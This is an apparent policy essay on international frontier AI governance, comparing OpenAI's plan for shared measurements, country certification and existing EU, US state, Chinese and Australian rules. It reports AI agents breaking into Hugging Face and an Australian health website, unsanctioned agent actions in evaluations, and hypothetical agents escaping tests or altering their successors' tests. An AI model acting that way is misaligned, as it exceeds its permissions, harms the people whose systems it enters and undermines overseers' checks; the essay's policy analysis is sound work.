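If the United States and China can each block a common limit, governments might make more progress with a narrower agreement. They could share measurements, definitions and incident reports, and each could then decide what to require of developers.

### OpenAI's plan for shared measurements

OpenAI proposed an arrangement of this kind on 21 September 2026. Its main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* reports the company's warning that people could lose practical control of AI development because they no longer understood the research. OpenAI said that fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely. As a preview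 of the danger, it cited the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (2026) adds that OpenAI did not regard the break-in as a direct result of self-improvement.

The proposed standards would measure progress towards self-improvement and how much research AI does on its own inside a company. Laboratories currently choose which figures to publish. Anthropic has said that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its own projects, according to Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026). But a model can write most of the code while people still choose every experiment. With a common measure, a government could compare how far two laboratories had automated their research.

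The standards would also specify which automated research should trigger immediate review by a person. One trigger might be an agent's attempt to change the tests its successor has to pass. OpenAI wants common severity levels and reporting thresholds for incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Incidents are currently hard even to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents across ten evaluation runs. Without a shared rule, one country could count these actions as 19 incidents, another as ten, and a third as none because nobody was hurt.

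OpenAI stated that the standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements for AI models". Each government would decide whether to write the standards into its own law. The company compared this with aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards without giving up their authority. But national authorities in both fields require approval, such as a certificate for an airliner or a licence for a bank. A government that adopted OpenAI's standards could add an approval requirement, but nothing in the plan would encourage it to.

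The plan also gives the United States a special position. OpenAI says the standards should not favour particular countries, but it wants the American testing centre, CAISI, to coordinate the work. A Chinese official might reasonably doubt that an office of the US Commerce Department would be neutral about Chinese models.

### The network of institutes

OpenAI would build on the AI safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. It named those of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Most of these countries already belong to the network that ran the joint tests on Llama and on agents. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name omits the word "safety" and describes the network's work accurately,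 since members compare methods but can't give orders to developers or one another.

Most institutes have little power at home either. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no frontier developer but matter as markets or regulators. Almost none of the bodies that evaluated models there had the power to act on their findings. If such an institute found that a model could help someone make a weapon, it could publish the result or tell a minister, but it would have to wait for others to act.

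In June, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* suggested that national institutions recognise one another's evidence, so that a developer would not have to repeat every test in every country. The company had helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn general standards into specific criteria that outside assessors can check. Mutual recognition should work for simple requirements, such as whether a developer keeps logs. For the hardest judgements, it would face the same distrust that led governments to stop accepting one another's higher computer-security certificates.

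### From shared measurements to shared limits

OpenAI's requests to governments changed several times in 2026. In June, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo. The company's blueprint for American law, published the same month, was more cautious. A passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* says that CAISI's role should be to evaluate models and recommend safeguards, but "not to approve or block deployments".

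On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026). The plan for shared measurements followed 12 days later. In November, Pachocki, Altman and Brockman proposed common limits on capability.

The September and November proposals don't strictly contradict each other, because companies could agree on a limit without any government licensing them. But according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wants common limits because a company that pauses alone is at a competitive disadvantage. That is also an objection to its September plan, because if every country measured models the same way but only some set limits, a careful laboratory would still be at that disadvantage.

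### Certifying countries

A stronger version of the alternative would penalise countries with weak rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them. The proposal is modelled partly on the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses how well governments fight money laundering and publishes lists of those that do badly.

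Members could refuse to import products whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country, and could stop selling advanced chips to it. Suppose a country's AI companies export $20 billion a year, and strict rules would cost them $3 billion. If the members buy only 10% of those exports, the country loses $2 billion by staying uncertified, so keeping weak rules is still cheaper. If they buy 70%, it loses $14 billion and has good reason to join. The break-even point is 15%, which suggests a fairly small group of large markets could start the scheme. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* also envisages starting with a few major players.

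Trade sanctions usually fail because each country hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate. They admit that if a key market left, the remaining members might have to choose between restricting trade with it and leaving too, and the scheme could collapse. The United States is the most obvious example, because few governments would ban American AI to keep a certificate.

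National regulators would inspect their own companies, so no Chinese inspector would need to enter OpenAI. This would reduce the risk of spying, but the international organisation would have to judge whether a government was enforcing its rules honestly with less information than the government had. It could inspect companies directly for small countries that asked it to. The scheme would not cover military AI.

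The paper describes a possible minimum standard under which countries would license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. It gives 10²⁴ operations as an example threshold for a large run, which its authors expected to change. In 2026 that threshold would cover the largest run by Magic, which is not among the leading developers. Countries could choose their own legal methods as long as they met the standard.

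### How close are existing rules?

American states have tried something like compatible standards. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard. California came first, New York adopted much the same approach, and Illinois added independent checks. The table compares these laws with EU and Chinese rules and with Australia's plan, as described in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

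| Rules | Who is covered | Testing | Outside audit | Incident reports | Approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developers evaluate models, usually with outside evaluators as well | No general audit of the company | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None, but the European Commission can restrict a model later |
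| California, SB 53 as enacted | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Much as in California | None | Within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Risk assessments, with published results | Yes | Serious safety incidents | Not among the core duties Lehane lists |
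| China, generative AI rules | Providers of services to the public in China | Security assessment, mostly for banned content | Officials review the provider's assessment | Serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within hours | Registration before launch for services that could influence public opinion |
| Australia, plan of 10 November 2026 | Frontier companies that wish to operate there; thresholds undecided | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Not specified beyond the evaluation | "Rapidly"; no deadline yet | None announced |

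Signing the EU code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act duties the code covers.

The rules agree most on incident reporting, but the reports they produce wouldn't be comparable. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, enters a hospital's network and reads patient files, but hurts nobody. Under the EU code, this would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which developers have to report within five days. Under SB 53 as enacted, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the developer might never report it to California. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two regimes that found their harm categories differ. It also found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine several small related incidents into one large enough to report.

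OpenAI noticed part of this gap after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that the company asked for a tougher version of a law it had opposed. According to Lehane, OpenAI wanted developers to notify an organisation promptly if a model bypassed the organisation's security without permission and accessed protected systems or information.

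The rules differ most on approval before release. In the table, only China's come close to requiring it, and they mainly concern what a chatbot says, not whether it can break into a network. But the table leaves out American federal practice. Engadget's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* reports that the June executive order on voluntary testing set a 30-day review, cut from 90 days in an earlier draft after industry objections. The government still stopped or limited two releases that month. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a former White House staff member calls the result a licensing system in practice, in which nobody knows the requirements for a licence. A country can therefore require approval in practice even if its statutes do not.

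Of the 20 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, 16 had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Australia could become the first to do so if it passes the law it has announced.

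### Speed, sovereignty and room to experiment

One country can set rules faster than 20 countries can agree on them. After OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health website, the government commissioned a review, and by 10 November it had accepted the review's 18 recommendations and announced compulsory standards. Negotiations for a treaty on the same subject would probably have barely begun by then. However, Australia had published no draft law and had not decided which companies to cover, what counts as an incident or how large the penalties would be. How fast a country acts also depends on its domestic politics. In the United States, the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections could renew efforts to pass AI safety rules in Congress, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, but President Trump still opposed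 broad restrictions.

National standards also let each country act on its own tolerance for risk. This would make the arrangement easier for the United States and Japan to accept, since both want to keep control of their rules.

There is a good case for letting governments try different rules for the lower-risk tiers. Illinois requires outside audits and California doesn't, so after a few years officials could see whether audited companies report more incidents or fix problems sooner. The comparison would work only if both states defined an incident the same way, which is a strong reason for governments to agree on definitions even if they agree on nothing else. The two states also regulate many of the same companies, so an audit for Illinois could improve safety in California and hide the audit's effect. This kind of experiment can't show which rules prevent rare catastrophes, because a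 state with weak rules could go years without one by luck.

OpenAI wants to limit some of this variety. In its June blueprint, it asks Congress to override state laws on the same frontier risks, according to thezvi. That would prevent conflicting duties but also stop states from trying stricter rules after the next incident. Lehane wrote in September that states should keep strengthening their standards until Congress acts.

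### Moving to a country with weaker rules

A developer that dislikes one country's rules can move its work to another. Moving its headquarters wouldn't help much if the first country regulates sales, as the EU does, because the company would still have to comply to keep selling there. Moving its training might help more. A company could train and use a dangerous model in a country with no rules and never sell it abroad, but the model's agents could still put foreign networks at risk if they escaped.

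Strict rules in a large market can improve safety elsewhere. Companies rebuilt their data systems to comply with European privacy law and then often used the same systems worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement over whether this will happen with AI. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. On the other, the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

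Both views are probably right about different duties. A developer needs to run a test for biological weapons only once, and its protection against theft covers every copy it holds. But Anthropic already sells products with identical weights and different safeguards, so a developer could apply strict filters in Europe and weak ones elsewhere. National rules are therefore more likely to spread good testing and security than good filters.

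A single standard would prevent relocation only if every country able to host a frontier laboratory joined and enforced it, since developers who wanted to avoid the rules could move to any country that did not. Certification could work nearly as well, because restrictions on chips and market access would make such a country a poor place to build a model. Without those restrictions, shared measurements would show where the rules were weakest but do little to stop developers from moving there.

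### Open-weight releases

If 19 countries forbid developers to publish a dangerous model's weights and one allows it, people in all 20 can download the model. Import restrictions work badly here, because a download doesn't pass through customs and a product designed with the model's help may show no trace of it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods.

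Lehane argues that frontier rules should not become a way to restrict open weights, because most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier. But he expects open models to approach today's frontier soon. A country that wanted to stop the most dangerous releases would then need cooperation from the countries where the models' developers work, most importantly China.

A single standard could prevent new releases if it bound those countries. It couldn't recall a model that people had already downloaded, so its value would depend on how early it took effect. Until then, countries could at least warn one another before a release, which would give hospitals and banks some time to repair their systems.

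### A common stopping point

Under OpenAI's September plan, no government would have to stop a model even if every institute agreed that it had reached a dangerous level. Suppose one country sets its limit at 160 on a capability index and another sets its limit at 170. Developers in the second country can continue to 170, so the first country has to either raise its limit or let its developers fall behind. If it raises its limit to 170 and the second country responds by going to 180, both countries will have exceeded the level they first thought safe, even though their measurements agreed throughout.

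Certification would help if the minimum standard included a limit, but the members would first have to agree on the number. Compatible national standards would solve the problem only after that agreement, and on this issue they would then amount to a single standard. Members could still write the limit into their own national laws, provided that none could raise it alone.
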